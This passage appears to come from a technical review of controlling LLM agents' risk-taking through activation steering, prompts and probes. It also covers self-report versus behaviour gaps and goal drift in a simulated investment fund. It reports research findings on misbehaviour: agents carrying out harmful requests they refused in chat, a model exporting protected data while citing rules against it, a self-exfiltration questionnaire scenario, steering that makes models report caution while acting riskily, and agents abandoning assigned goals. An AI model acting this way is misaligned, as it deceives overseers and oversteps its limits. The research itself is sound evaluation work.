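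Chen and colleagues call this concept leakage, and plot it only for the prompts. By design, steering changes a single feature at the layer where the program adds the direction, but later layers can spread the change to other concepts. Adding a neutral sentence to the prompt would also change some activations, so comparing its effects with those of the risk instruction would show how much of the leakage comes from the instruction's meaning.

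Leakage matters if it changes decisions, and here it apparently did. The researchers offered the model two projects with identical risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million, so the first was better under any attitude to risk. The model chose the $12 million project at every steering strength tested, but switched to the $7 million one when the prompt specified a large enough increase in risk aversion. It may have interpreted the instruction as a hint that the more modest option was the right answer. The cautious bidders in the auctions described earlier made a similar mistake when they lowered bids that could never have lost them money.

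In a much larger test of optimism, the model classified about 2.1 million news alerts as good or bad for a company's shares. The researchers adjusted its optimism with a feature for positive sentiment or with instructions such as "less optimistic". The table gives the proportion of alerts that the model called good. The two methods' settings are on different scales, so only the pattern within each row is comparable.

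| Setting | −100 | −50 | −30 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 58.4% | 61.6% | 64.2% | 67.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 77.4% |
| Prompting | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 67.6% | 84.8% | 83.2% | 92.6% |

Steering never moved the model's optimism in the opposite direction to the one intended, but two of the six steps between prompts did. Any prompt asking for less optimism made the model label almost all news as bad. With no adjustment to the model, buying the shares it judged to have good news and betting against the rest had an annual Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 4.24. Steering the model towards pessimism raised this to 4.51, while the two most extreme prompts reduced it to 0.28 and 1.67.

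However, the steering range was narrow. Only 48.7% of the alerts had a positive return, but the model still called 58.4% of them good at the most pessimistic setting. Matching the true rate would have required stronger steering or a different steering direction.

### Switching points in a lottery

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, studied a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In each condition, 40 agents chose between a sure 50 tokens of play money and a 50% chance of winning a prize. The researchers varied the prize from 10 to 180 tokens and recorded the prize at which the agents switched to the gamble. A risk-neutral agent switches at 100 tokens.

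| Control | Prize at which agents switched |
|---|---|
| None | About 125 |
| "Barely risky" in the prompt | No change |
| "Slightly risky" in the prompt | 20 to 25 |
| Risk-taking persona | 20 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | About 140 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 97 to 101 |
| Two autoencoder features, moderate strength | Gradually, from about 75 |
| The same features, greater strength | 65 to 70 |
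| The same features, high strength | Just above 50 |
| Linear probe | Chosen targets from about 30 to 200 |

Without any control, the agents were mildly risk-averse. Their switching point of 125 implies an r of about 0.24. Someone with that attitude to risk would pay at most about $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. The wording of a persona had either no effect or an extreme one.

A taste for risk cannot explain the extreme effect, because an agent that gambles for a prize of 20 tokens gets less than the sure 50 even if it wins. The agents steered with autoencoder features switched to the gamble only once the prize exceeded 50, so their choices were very bold but still consistent with wanting more money.

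The probe gave the finest control. Fan and colleagues searched for the strength that would produce each target switching point, and missed the targets by about 2 tokens on average. A cautious switching point of 200 corresponds to the square-root utility curve described earlier. This precision did not prevent senseless settings, because targets below 50 made the agents accept gambles that would leave them worse off even if they won, as the persona had.

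The advantage of steering depended on the task and on the quality of the competing prompt. In the lottery, better prompts did not produce the missing levels of risk-taking. The researchers gave the model six worked examples and varied how many chose the gamble, from none to all six, but the switching point stayed between 97 and 101. The reasoning in the examples may have led the model to calculate expected values regardless of the choices shown. That result would suit an operator who wanted risk neutrality, but not one who wanted to adjust risk-taking by degrees.

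Prompting compared more favourably with probes in the ultimatum game, where an agent decides whether to accept a share of 100 tokens or leave both players with nothing. Changing the mix of worked examples moved the smallest acceptable offer in steps from roughly 10 to 40 tokens, while probes moved it between 30 and 60.

Prompts did even better on creative tasks. Five language models scored lists of uses for a brick on a ten-point scale. Steering with autoencoder features lowered the average score by 0.23 points, while asking the model to reason first raised it by 1.52. On improvements to a stapler, steering added 0.45 points and the best prompt added 0.59. A probe could change the creativity scores but was poorly calibrated. Raising the target from 3 to 9 raised the brick score from about 4.0 to 8.2, which is 0.7 points for every point requested.

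### Directions from a model's own gambles

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, derived a direction from choices that Gemma-2-9B made itself. The model repeatedly chose between two gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with various probabilities. A program kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a random one and asked again, 3,000 times in all. The method assumes that the model picks a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

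π(z′)/(π(z) + π(z′))

where π measures how attractive each gamble is to the model. Over a long run, gambles then appear in the record in proportion to π. One that is three times as attractive as another wins 75% of their direct contests and appears three times as often.

The researchers next asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. They fitted a regression to predict π from the activations and used its coefficients as the steering direction. A second version replaced π with the model's stated willingness to pay for each gamble.

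They tested the directions on four classic choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, at strengths from −900 to 900. Both versions made the model take more risk at positive strengths and less at negative ones. A direction derived from contrasting words, such as "hazard" and "shelter", had little effect. Words about danger apparently activate a different direction from the one that affects choices between gambles, so an operator should derive the direction from decisions like those the agent will make.

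The model's choices were easiest to steer at layer 39, close to the output, while its ratings of everyday dangers responded most at much earlier layers. Steering towards boldness also made the model describe dangers more mildly. For example, it called the theft of a cable connection a fairly minor offence. Wang and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to seek risk, although a change in how a model describes danger does not necessarily come with a matching change in its behaviour.

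It is doubtful whether these directions represent an attitude to risk. The regression by Zhu and colleagues predicts how attractive a gamble is, which depends heavily on how much it pays. Fan and colleagues trained their probe on lottery trials labelled by whether the model had gambled. Since the model gambled when the prize was large, the probe may have learned to detect a large prize.

Adding such a direction could make every gamble look better without changing how the agent weighs risk against gain. This could explain why the agents preferred an even chance of 30 tokens to a sure 50. A tester can check for this by including choices where one option is better under any attitude to risk, like the $12 million project.

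### When more strength gives less of the behaviour

The toy curve levels off at high strengths, but a real model's results can get worse. Bas and Novak (*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, harmful tendencies, writing styles, social types such as a pirate, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They found each steering direction by contrasting examples and tested strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

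The trait scores rose with steering strength, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. This is probably because a large added direction overwhelms the other information in h. If h has a length of 100, adding a direction with a length of 20 leaves most of the information about the question intact. At a length of 500, the later layers receive mostly the direction, and the model has too little information about a trade to express caution about it.

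When a control has an inverted-U response, increasing its strength produces more of the behaviour up to a peak and less beyond it. The safe range has to end before the peak, which the operator can find only by testing. Bas and Novak tested whether the distance between a behaviour's positive and negative examples predicted how well it responded to steering, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.045). For at least one behaviour, a vegan persona, using more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

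Success also depended on the kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as flattery and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general disposition but cannot supply facts or a detailed identity. An attitude to risk is closer to a personality trait than to an impersonation of Marie Curie, so their conclusion favours using steering to control an agent's attitude to risk.

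However, responses were much less relevant and coherent with steering than with prompts. Average relevance was 44.0, compared with roughly 80, and average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all the trials, possibly including many at excessive steering strengths, so they may exaggerate the damage at a well-chosen strength.

The lottery and investment experiments could easily miss this kind of damage because both Chen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the two permitted answers, rescaled to add up to one. Even if a strongly steered model would produce a stray word 90% of the time, the permitted answers could still split 60:40 after rescaling, and the chart would look smooth. A tester should therefore also record how often the model gives a usable answer.

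### Exact instructions and longer tasks

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering produces a requested behaviour while the model still performs its task. They compared a plain instruction with five or six internal methods per model, including contrasts and probes, on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder only on Gemma.

One task imposed simple rules on answers to ordinary questions: write in lowercase, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, or end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" The researchers found the steering directions by comparing the model's activations with and without the written rule in the prompt on 1,014 questions. They then removed the rule and steered the model on 1,014 new questions.

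A separate task used 600 conversations in which an agent had to call software tools over several turns, ask for missing information and recognise when no suitable tool was available. The table shows success rates for the prompt and for the best internal method on each model.

| Model | Answer rules: prompt | Answer rules: best internal | Multi-turn tools: prompt | Multi-turn tools: best internal |
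|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 39.3% | 9.50% | 10.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.9% | 28.0% | 4.67% | 7.00% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.9% | 34.0% | 1.00% | 1.17% |

Prompting was far better than steering at the answer rules. Steering worked best for lowercase writing, which requires the same tendency at every token. It never produced the fixed ending, on any model or with any internal method. That rule requires a particular sentence at the end of the answer, but steering pushes the model towards "Hope this helps!" throughout.

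Steering led on multi-turn tool use, but by only 6, 14 and 1 conversations out of 600. The comparison also uses the best of several internal methods, chosen after the results were known, which favours steering. Success rates were so low that no version of these agents would be fit to use.

A better first decision did not always lead to a better outcome either. In single-turn tests on Qwen, one internal method chose correctly between calling a tool, asking a question and declining in 42.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% for prompting. But after the user supplied what was missing, the steered agent succeeded in 16.25% of cases, compared with 24.5% for the prompted one.

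Cai and colleagues also tried to shorten the models' reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy. The internal results below come from the method that shortened it most.

| Model | Accuracy without control | Prompt: change in length, accuracy | Internal method: change in length, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | −41.5%, 77.0% | −3.2%, 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.6% | −29.6%, 47.2% | −22.8%, 33.8% |
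| Gemma-2-9B | 48.4% | −38.4%, 43.8% | −2.3%, 48.4% |

Steering barely shortened the reasoning on Qwen and Gemma. It shortened Llama's reasoning considerably, but it also lowered accuracy by almost 17 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the prompt.

The results were better when the aim was to improve mathematical accuracy. The best internal method raised accuracy on the same kind of problems by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model. These gains did not carry over consistently to two mathematics competitions. On Llama, for example, a direction that raised accuracy on the original problems raised it in one competition and lowered it in the other.

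### Fine adjustment and task success

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues and Fan and colleagues measured how finely a control can shift a choice between two options. Cai and colleagues tested whether the model followed an exact rule or finished a task, and they report a single result for each method rather than a curve over many strengths. A control can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, steering can place a lottery switching point within 2 tokens of its target and still fail to make the model end an answer with three given words.

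Pushing the activations in one direction can make a model choose the gamble more often, because that change is a matter of degree. A rule about the last sentence depends on timing and exact content, which a model can get from a written instruction. An operator could therefore put the task, the format and any exact rules in the prompt, and use steering only for an attitude that must be adjustable across many levels.

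For a trading agent, even that division of labour is only a reasonable guess. The risk experiments used single choices with short answers, and the benchmark's agent tasks did not involve risk. Neither shows whether a steered agent can read the news, place a series of orders and take a predictable amount of risk throughout.

### Imitating a prompt token by token

One reason for the gap may be that ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as a form of steering that the model performs on itself. They take a response the model wrote under an instruction and run it through the model twice, with and without that instruction. The difference in activations at each token is the steering that the instruction applied there.

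These differences varied greatly in size, whereas ordinary steering would give them all the same direction and size. When the researchers instructed Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user, the instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others.

Their method keeps a single direction but calculates a separate strength for each token from the activations there:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

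The number α still sets the overall strength. Suppose w · h + b is −0.5, 0.2 and 3 at three tokens. With α at 1, the program adds nothing at the first, 0.2 times the direction at the second and 3 times at the third. Ordinary steering with the same total would add about 1.07 times the direction at each token, which is too much for the first two and too little for the last.

To train w, b and v, Heyman and Vandeputte collect responses written under the instruction. They can discard responses that are incoherent or lack the intended trait, so that training uses only those where the prompt worked. Training then reduces the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produced. Another version makes the prompted response as likely as possible, without requiring the activations to match. The program can steer at one layer or at all of them.

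On three benchmarks, the method did better than existing steering methods, especially among coherent answers. It also compared well with prompting on two of them, a test of personas and AxBench. AxBench measures whether a response expresses a given concept, stays fluent and follows the user's request. High scores on these benchmarks show that the steered model has the intended trait, but they don't show that each step in α changes its behaviour by a predictable amount.

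A steering direction trained to imitate a prompted model can also copy mistakes the prompt causes. For example, if prompting a model to be "risk-averse" makes it lower bids that carry no risk, a direction trained on those responses could do the same. Filtering out bad examples helps only if the filter checks for that mistake, and a judge that scores traits and coherence would probably miss it.

### Access and calibration

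Steering requires access to the activations, which users of a closed model rarely have. Chen and colleagues could test their risk prompts on GPT-5.5, but did their steering on Gemma-2-9B. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) built a slider that moves a chatbot's restaurant suggestions from budget to luxury. They had to leave out closed models for the same reason, and used five open ones with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters. In principle, a company that runs a closed model could offer customers such a slider without giving them the activations.

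Bo and colleagues steered only one preference at a time in their main experiments, because too much steering makes a model unstable. An operator who wants separate controls for risk, thoroughness and politeness may face the same limit. Each added direction changes the activations further, which brings the model closer to instability. If two directions overlap, adjusting one will also affect the behaviour that the other controls.

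Steering strength has no natural unit. The experiments described here used values from −900 to 900 for a direction of length 1 in Gemma-2-9B, from 1 to 20 for contrasts in Llama 3.1 8B, and between −1 and 1 for autoencoder features in Llama-3.3-70B. A setting of 10 could therefore be negligible in one system and destructive in another. Chen and colleagues found that even within one model, the effect of a given strength depends on the feature and the decision.

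The direction is also specific to one model. Steering a new model requires new activations and a new probe or contrast, and possibly a new sparse autoencoder, which takes much more data and compute to train. A probe needs only hundreds of labelled examples, so it is usually the more practical choice for an operator who already knows which trait to control.

Calibration then means measuring behaviour at several strengths and using the results to estimate which strength will produce the behaviour the operator wants. Suppose a trading agent invests an average of 30% of its account at a strength of 0, 22% at 2 and 10% at 4. An operator who wants 16% would try a strength of 3, halfway between the last two, and check the result on situations not used in the calibration. The operator should also check for side effects at each strength. If the agent's news summaries become less accurate from 3.5,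 the operator should cap the strength below that, even if the agent is more cautious at 4.

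## Checking that behaviour changed, and not only self-description

An operator who has set an agent to be cautious can ask it how cautious it is. Researchers call the answer a self-report. Asking is quick, while measuring the agent's trades takes many runs. If the agent rated its appetite for risk at 8 out of 10 before the change and at 2 afterwards, the control appears to work.

An agent whose system prompt describes it as careful can repeat that description when asked about itself, without trading any differently. With a decision rule, the self-report can instead miss a real change. The model never receives the risk parameter, so its self-report would stay the same even if the formula halved every trade.

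Some of the evidence described earlier for prompts has this weakness. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of cautious and aggressive personas with a questionnaire, so we can't tell from their result how much the model's gambles would have changed.

### Describing an action and taking it

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that present a model with a short scenario and ask what it would do. Judging an agent by these answers assumes that the same model will do what it said once a surrounding program lets it act, and that its behaviour in the tested situations will carry over to other real ones. The paper concentrates on the first assumption.

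In one of its examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent working at the same company would instead receive chat messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and an email announcing a switch to a new version of the model the next day. It would have to work out that the switch meant its own retirement, and it would not be given two answers to choose from. It would also act over many steps, respond to the results and perhaps keep notes.

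The strongest evidence compares the same model in conversation and as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They also cite agents' higher scores on ability tests, which is weaker support because a difference in ability is not a difference in inclination. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

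A model's words and actions can conflict even within one reply. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that cited data protection rules in its text while calling the tools to query and export the protected data. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), more than one in twelve cases with a substantive tool call combined a harmful action with a refusal or ethical objection, though the rate varied greatly between models.

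A promise to comply can also be uninformative because every agent makes it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents expressed strong commitment to their policy in every run, but broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Asking agents about their commitment therefore could not identify the runs in which they broke the policy, though a more specific question might have done better.

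### Better questions

Earlier questionnaires may have failed because they were too general, since even in people broad personality traits only weakly predict particular actions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, such as whether they meant to turn cards carefully in a card game, and then had them do the task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between intention and behaviour over three tasks was 0.40, similar to that found in people. Broad traits did not predict behaviour.

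Risk-taking gave the weakest of the three results. In the card game the correlation was 0.22, so stated intentions accounted for about 5% of the variation in choices. It was 0.12 when the questions and the game were in separate conversations. In a test of conformity, separation reduced the correlation from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the models had been following their own earlier answers. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not generally make behaviour match them. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking models about their behaviour in one conversation and testing it in another.

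Self-reports can fail to match behaviour even when the questions are designed for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used 300 items about habits such as needless refusals and disclaimers. The answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. On responsiveness, self-reports agreed more closely with language-model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a self-report is accurate.

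Leading models of 2026 also describe themselves imperfectly in longer tasks. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 habits, such as when an agent asks the user questions, over 86 everyday tasks. They then asked 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to pick the description that fitted their usual behaviour. The models picked correctly for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. They may have beaten chance partly by knowing what assistants usually do, since many of them had similar habits.

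An operator can't correct a model's self-reports by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour. The gap was largest for emotional impulsivity, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices showed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within individual models, higher self-ratings on several traits went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

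### Steering the answer and the choice together

A questionnaire and a card game are different prompts, so a mismatch between a model's answers in one and its play in the other could come from the text around the question. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with activation steering on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They added the same directions to a model's activations while it answered questionnaires and while it made risky choices, and checked whether both changed.

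In the card task, 32 cards lie face down. Most add points, but turning over one of a known number of loss cards brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the balloon task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and its money is lost. In both tasks, the model states in advance how many cards it will turn over or how many pumps it will make, and a higher number means more risk.

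The researchers did not sample answers. They read the probability of each possible number k and calculated, for the card task,

score = log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16)

Suppose steering towards risk gives a 30% chance of turning more than 16 cards, and steering the same distance towards caution gives 12%. The scores are −0.85 and −1.99, and the difference, called the swing, is about 1.1. The score depends only on whether the model turns more than half the deck, so a model that went from turning 3 cards to turning 12 could be taking much more risk while its score barely changed.

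One questionnaire had 44 statements about personality, none of which mentioned risk. The researchers combined its scores to match the profile of people who take more risks, who are more extraverted and open, and less anxious, agreeable and conscientious. The other questionnaire asked how likely the model was to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horse races.

The steering directions were built in nine ways, from four kinds of material. Each effect in the table is a median swing divided by the standard deviation of the swings from random directions.

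| Source of the direction | Ways | Example | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 2 | Rounds in which it favoured many cards against rounds in which it favoured few | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 3 | Someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
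| Personality profiles | 2 | Someone outgoing, imaginative and careless | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Adding almost anything to the activations changes a model's answers a little, and some models react far more than others. As a control, the researchers applied eight random directions to each model at the same strength. A real direction passed only if its average swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, on the intended side. A test against zero would have been too easy to pass, because each result combined 20 variations of the set-up, so even a change of a fraction of a card would have counted.

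Trait descriptions, including the personality profiles, passed in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Even at up to eight times the normal strength, the descriptions' average effect on behaviour stayed within the control range. At twice the normal strength and above, two directions meant to encourage risk made Qwen more cautious in the card task.

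Directions built from the model's own choices passed all 16 behavioural tests while barely affecting self-report. However, they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task. In one method, the direction built from balloon choices moved the balloon score by 1.63 but the card score by only 0.03, which is hard to reconcile with the direction representing a general appetite for risk. A model presumably favours taking more cards when a round has few loss cards or large gains, so a direction built from card choices may represent a favourable round instead. Directions built from lotteries have the same problem. Poor transfer matters less to an operator whose agent does only one task, but even a trading agent meets markets that differ from those used to build its control.

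### Cues that look like risk

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, passing in 11 of 16 behavioural tests and 24 of 32 self-report tests. But "flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to turn over many cards as well as to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more directions from surface features. The one contrasting "Always turn over many cards" with "few cards" moved the card score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the command to take risks.

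They then removed these features from each steering direction v. If the vectors qᵢ have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span the surface features, the cleaned direction is

v′ = v − Σ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ

For example, if v is (3, 4) and the only surface feature is (1, 0), removing that feature gives v′ = (0, 4). After this removal, task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% range 18% to 47%), or 14% with a different way of averaging. The remaining effect was too small to pass the control at any strength tested. The same instructions kept most of their effect on self-report. Directions from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour.

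The treatment may remove too much, because a player takes risk in this game by turning many cards, so choosing "many" is partly the intended behaviour and partly a confound. The result still matters for an operator who wants the control to work in other tasks, because an agent that has only become inclined to choose large numbers would look bold when asked how many shares to buy and cautious when asked how much cash to keep.

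### Opposite answers and choices

The directions that moved behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that moved self-report, so the researchers could combine them:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to length 1

Here B moves behaviour, S moves self-report, β sets the share of S, and s is +1 or −1. Reported and enacted risk moved the same way in 91% of cases when s was +1, and in opposite directions in 77% of cases when s was −1 (69% to 89% depending on the model). Steering could therefore make a model report more caution while taking more risk, about as easily as the reverse.

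These figures count only the direction of each change, so even small changes qualify. They also exclude combinations in which S failed to move the questionnaire as intended; including those lowers the 77% to 70.5%. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 made opposition more common but cut the average effect on the card task from 42.4 to 8.8 control standard deviations. Someone has to build such a combination deliberately, with access to the activations, but the experiment shows that a model can pass a questionnaire while its behaviour moves the other way. Even without steering, reported and enacted risk pointed in opposite directions in 19 of 48 cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

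### The same texts as prompts

For the seven methods based on written text, the researchers also put that text in the system prompt. They compared the two controls by the behavioural share, b/(|b| + |s|), where b is the swing in behaviour and s the swing in self-report. If behaviour swings by 0.2 and self-report by 0.8, the share is 0.2.

The methods ranked similarly under prompting and steering, with a correlation of 0.62 across 28 combinations of method and model. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.57 and was never statistically significant, so the similarity is clear only in the pooled data. The median behavioural share under prompting was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for trait descriptions. Prompts also had larger effects than steering at its normal strength, by a median factor of 11 in raw log-odds.

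The researchers conclude that trait descriptions change behaviour little even as prompts, but a persona could change choices substantially and still have a low share if it changed self-report even more. For the thrill-seeking description, steering at eight times the normal strength had only 7% of the prompt's effect on behaviour. Okada and colleagues' personas, which never mentioned the task, also changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices a great deal. The prompt comparison therefore shows that a large change in self-report can come with a much smaller change in choices, but it doesn't show that personas fail to change behaviour.

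Both kinds of control therefore need a behavioural test. An operator who uses prompts has reason to describe the action wanted in the task, not only a character. The case for building a steering direction from the agent's own decisions is stronger, but the operator has to retest that direction on every task where it will be used.

### A procedure for checking a control

The main measurement should be a choice with consequences in the task, such as the size of an order or the exposure left after it. The operator should ask any questions about risk in a separate conversation, so that the agent cannot read its answers before it acts. The operator should also measure the behaviour that matters rather than one that is easier to see, because an agent may adopt a cautious tone without adopting cautious procedures. When Song and colleagues instructed Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest form of each habit,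 heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4% of runs, but citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1% to 6.6%.

The next step is to compare the intervention with changes that should have no effect. For steering, these are random directions at the same strength. For a prompt, they could be irrelevant instructions of similar length, such as a description of an unrelated profession. For fine-tuning, they could be models trained on choices with shuffled labels. Suppose eight irrelevant instructions lower a trading agent's average order by 0.1% of its wealth on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. By the standard used in the steering study, a cautious instruction would have to reduce orders by more than 0.8 points to pass. A reduction of 0.5 points would fail, because adding almost any text could produce it.

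A second task then tests whether the control changes the agent's attitude to risk or only one kind of answer. It should differ from the first in format as well as subject. For example, a trading agent could choose how much of a possible loss to insure, or decide whether to pay a supplier before delivery. If the control works only for share orders, the operator can still use it for those, but should not describe the agent as cautious in general.

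To check whether an agent is responding to surface cues in a prompt, the operator can ask a question to which a more cautious agent would give a larger number. Suppose an agent normally buys shares worth 5% of its wealth and keeps 40% in cash. Under a cautious prompt it buys 3%, which looks like success. A cautious agent should also keep more cash, so if it lowers the cash figure to 28% when asked how much to keep, the prompt has probably just made it write smaller numbers. The operator can also remove words such as "few" and "small" from the instruction as another check.

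The test also needs checking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose running safety assessments on models that are known to behave badly. An operator could apply this to risk-taking by building one agent that always takes the riskiest available action and another that always takes the safest. A test that cannot tell these two agents apart is useless for judging subtler settings.

Questionnaires can still help find side effects, such as a bold setting that makes an agent rate every danger as minor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also accept that well-designed questionnaires may suit narrow risks in chat, where the text is the behaviour. When an agent takes actions, its answers need checking against those actions before anyone relies on them.

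Short choices are an imperfect substitute for the agent's work too. The steering study measured the probabilities that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters assigned to single-number answers. Valid answers received 98% of the probability in the card task but only about 4% in the balloon task, because the models rarely replied with just a number. The balloon scores therefore describe a small part of what the models might have written. Neither task required the models to interpret news, call tools or recover from losses. Once a control has passed the short tests, the operator should compare complete runs with and without it, using the orders recorded in the account instead of the agent's summary.

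## Changing the objective during a run

An instruction or setting that works at the first step may stop working later, and the operator may come to want something different. There are three cases. In the first, the objective stays the same, but the agent receives news and messages that favour departing from it. In the second, the original instructions include a switch, such as "grow the fund to $5 billion, then cut its emissions", and the agent has to recognise when to make it. In the third, the operator rewrites the objective partway through. A reliable agent carries on as before in the first case but has to change its earlier behaviour in the other two.

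### A simulated fund with two opposing goals

The most direct evidence comes from a simulated investment fund in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). The agent manages the fund's portfolio in quarterly steps. It receives a budget, a list of shares, growth forecasts and news, and it can look up each company's emissions. The system prompt sets one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and pursuing each goal means buying different shares. The agent also receives emails and news articles that contain arguments for the opposite goal, but no direct instruction to change.

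The researchers tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, for goal drift, which is an agent's departure from its assigned objective. They measured drift through action by comparing the agent's purchases with those of an agent under no pressure. If the agent under no pressure puts 80% of its available money into the right shares and the tested agent puts in only 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra proportion of the portfolio still in the wrong shares at the end. An agent that invests all its new money correctly but never sells its old shares could score 0 for action and high for inaction.

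All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the fund with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer). They kept GPT-4o-mini for comparison. Each main experiment used ten random seeds, which determined the available shares and the messages. Their drift score at each step is

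GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/B

where A is the money in shares that fit the goal, M is the money in shares that fit the opposing goal, and B is the total budget. With 70 of every 100 dollars in the right shares and 30 in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the proportion in the wrong shares. An agent that holds only cash scores 0.5, the same as one that splits its money evenly between the two goals. An agent that drifts and then recovers returns to zero.

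The field has no standard measure of drift, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

### Pressure against a fixed goal

When given the profit goal and steadily pressured to cut emissions, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing profit for 30 steps, with minor fluctuations. In one run, GPT-4o-mini identified the share with the highest expected growth, but cited criticism of that company and bought shares in a wind-turbine maker instead.

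Menon and colleagues next gave the other models a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Qwen wrote about the fund's commitment to sustainability despite an instruction in its system prompt to ignore emissions. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal. An operator creates a similar situation by moving a running agent to another model, or by letting a cheap model start a task that a better one finishes.

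All the models inherited the same history, so the ten seeds do not show how often a weaker model's run would mislead its successor. The effect also depended on the prompt. In the main experiments, the system prompt stated that the budget covers previous investments, which the agent can sell. Without that statement, GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully. Most other models did slightly worse or about the same, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally better. Some apparent drift was therefore uncertainty about what the instruction covered.

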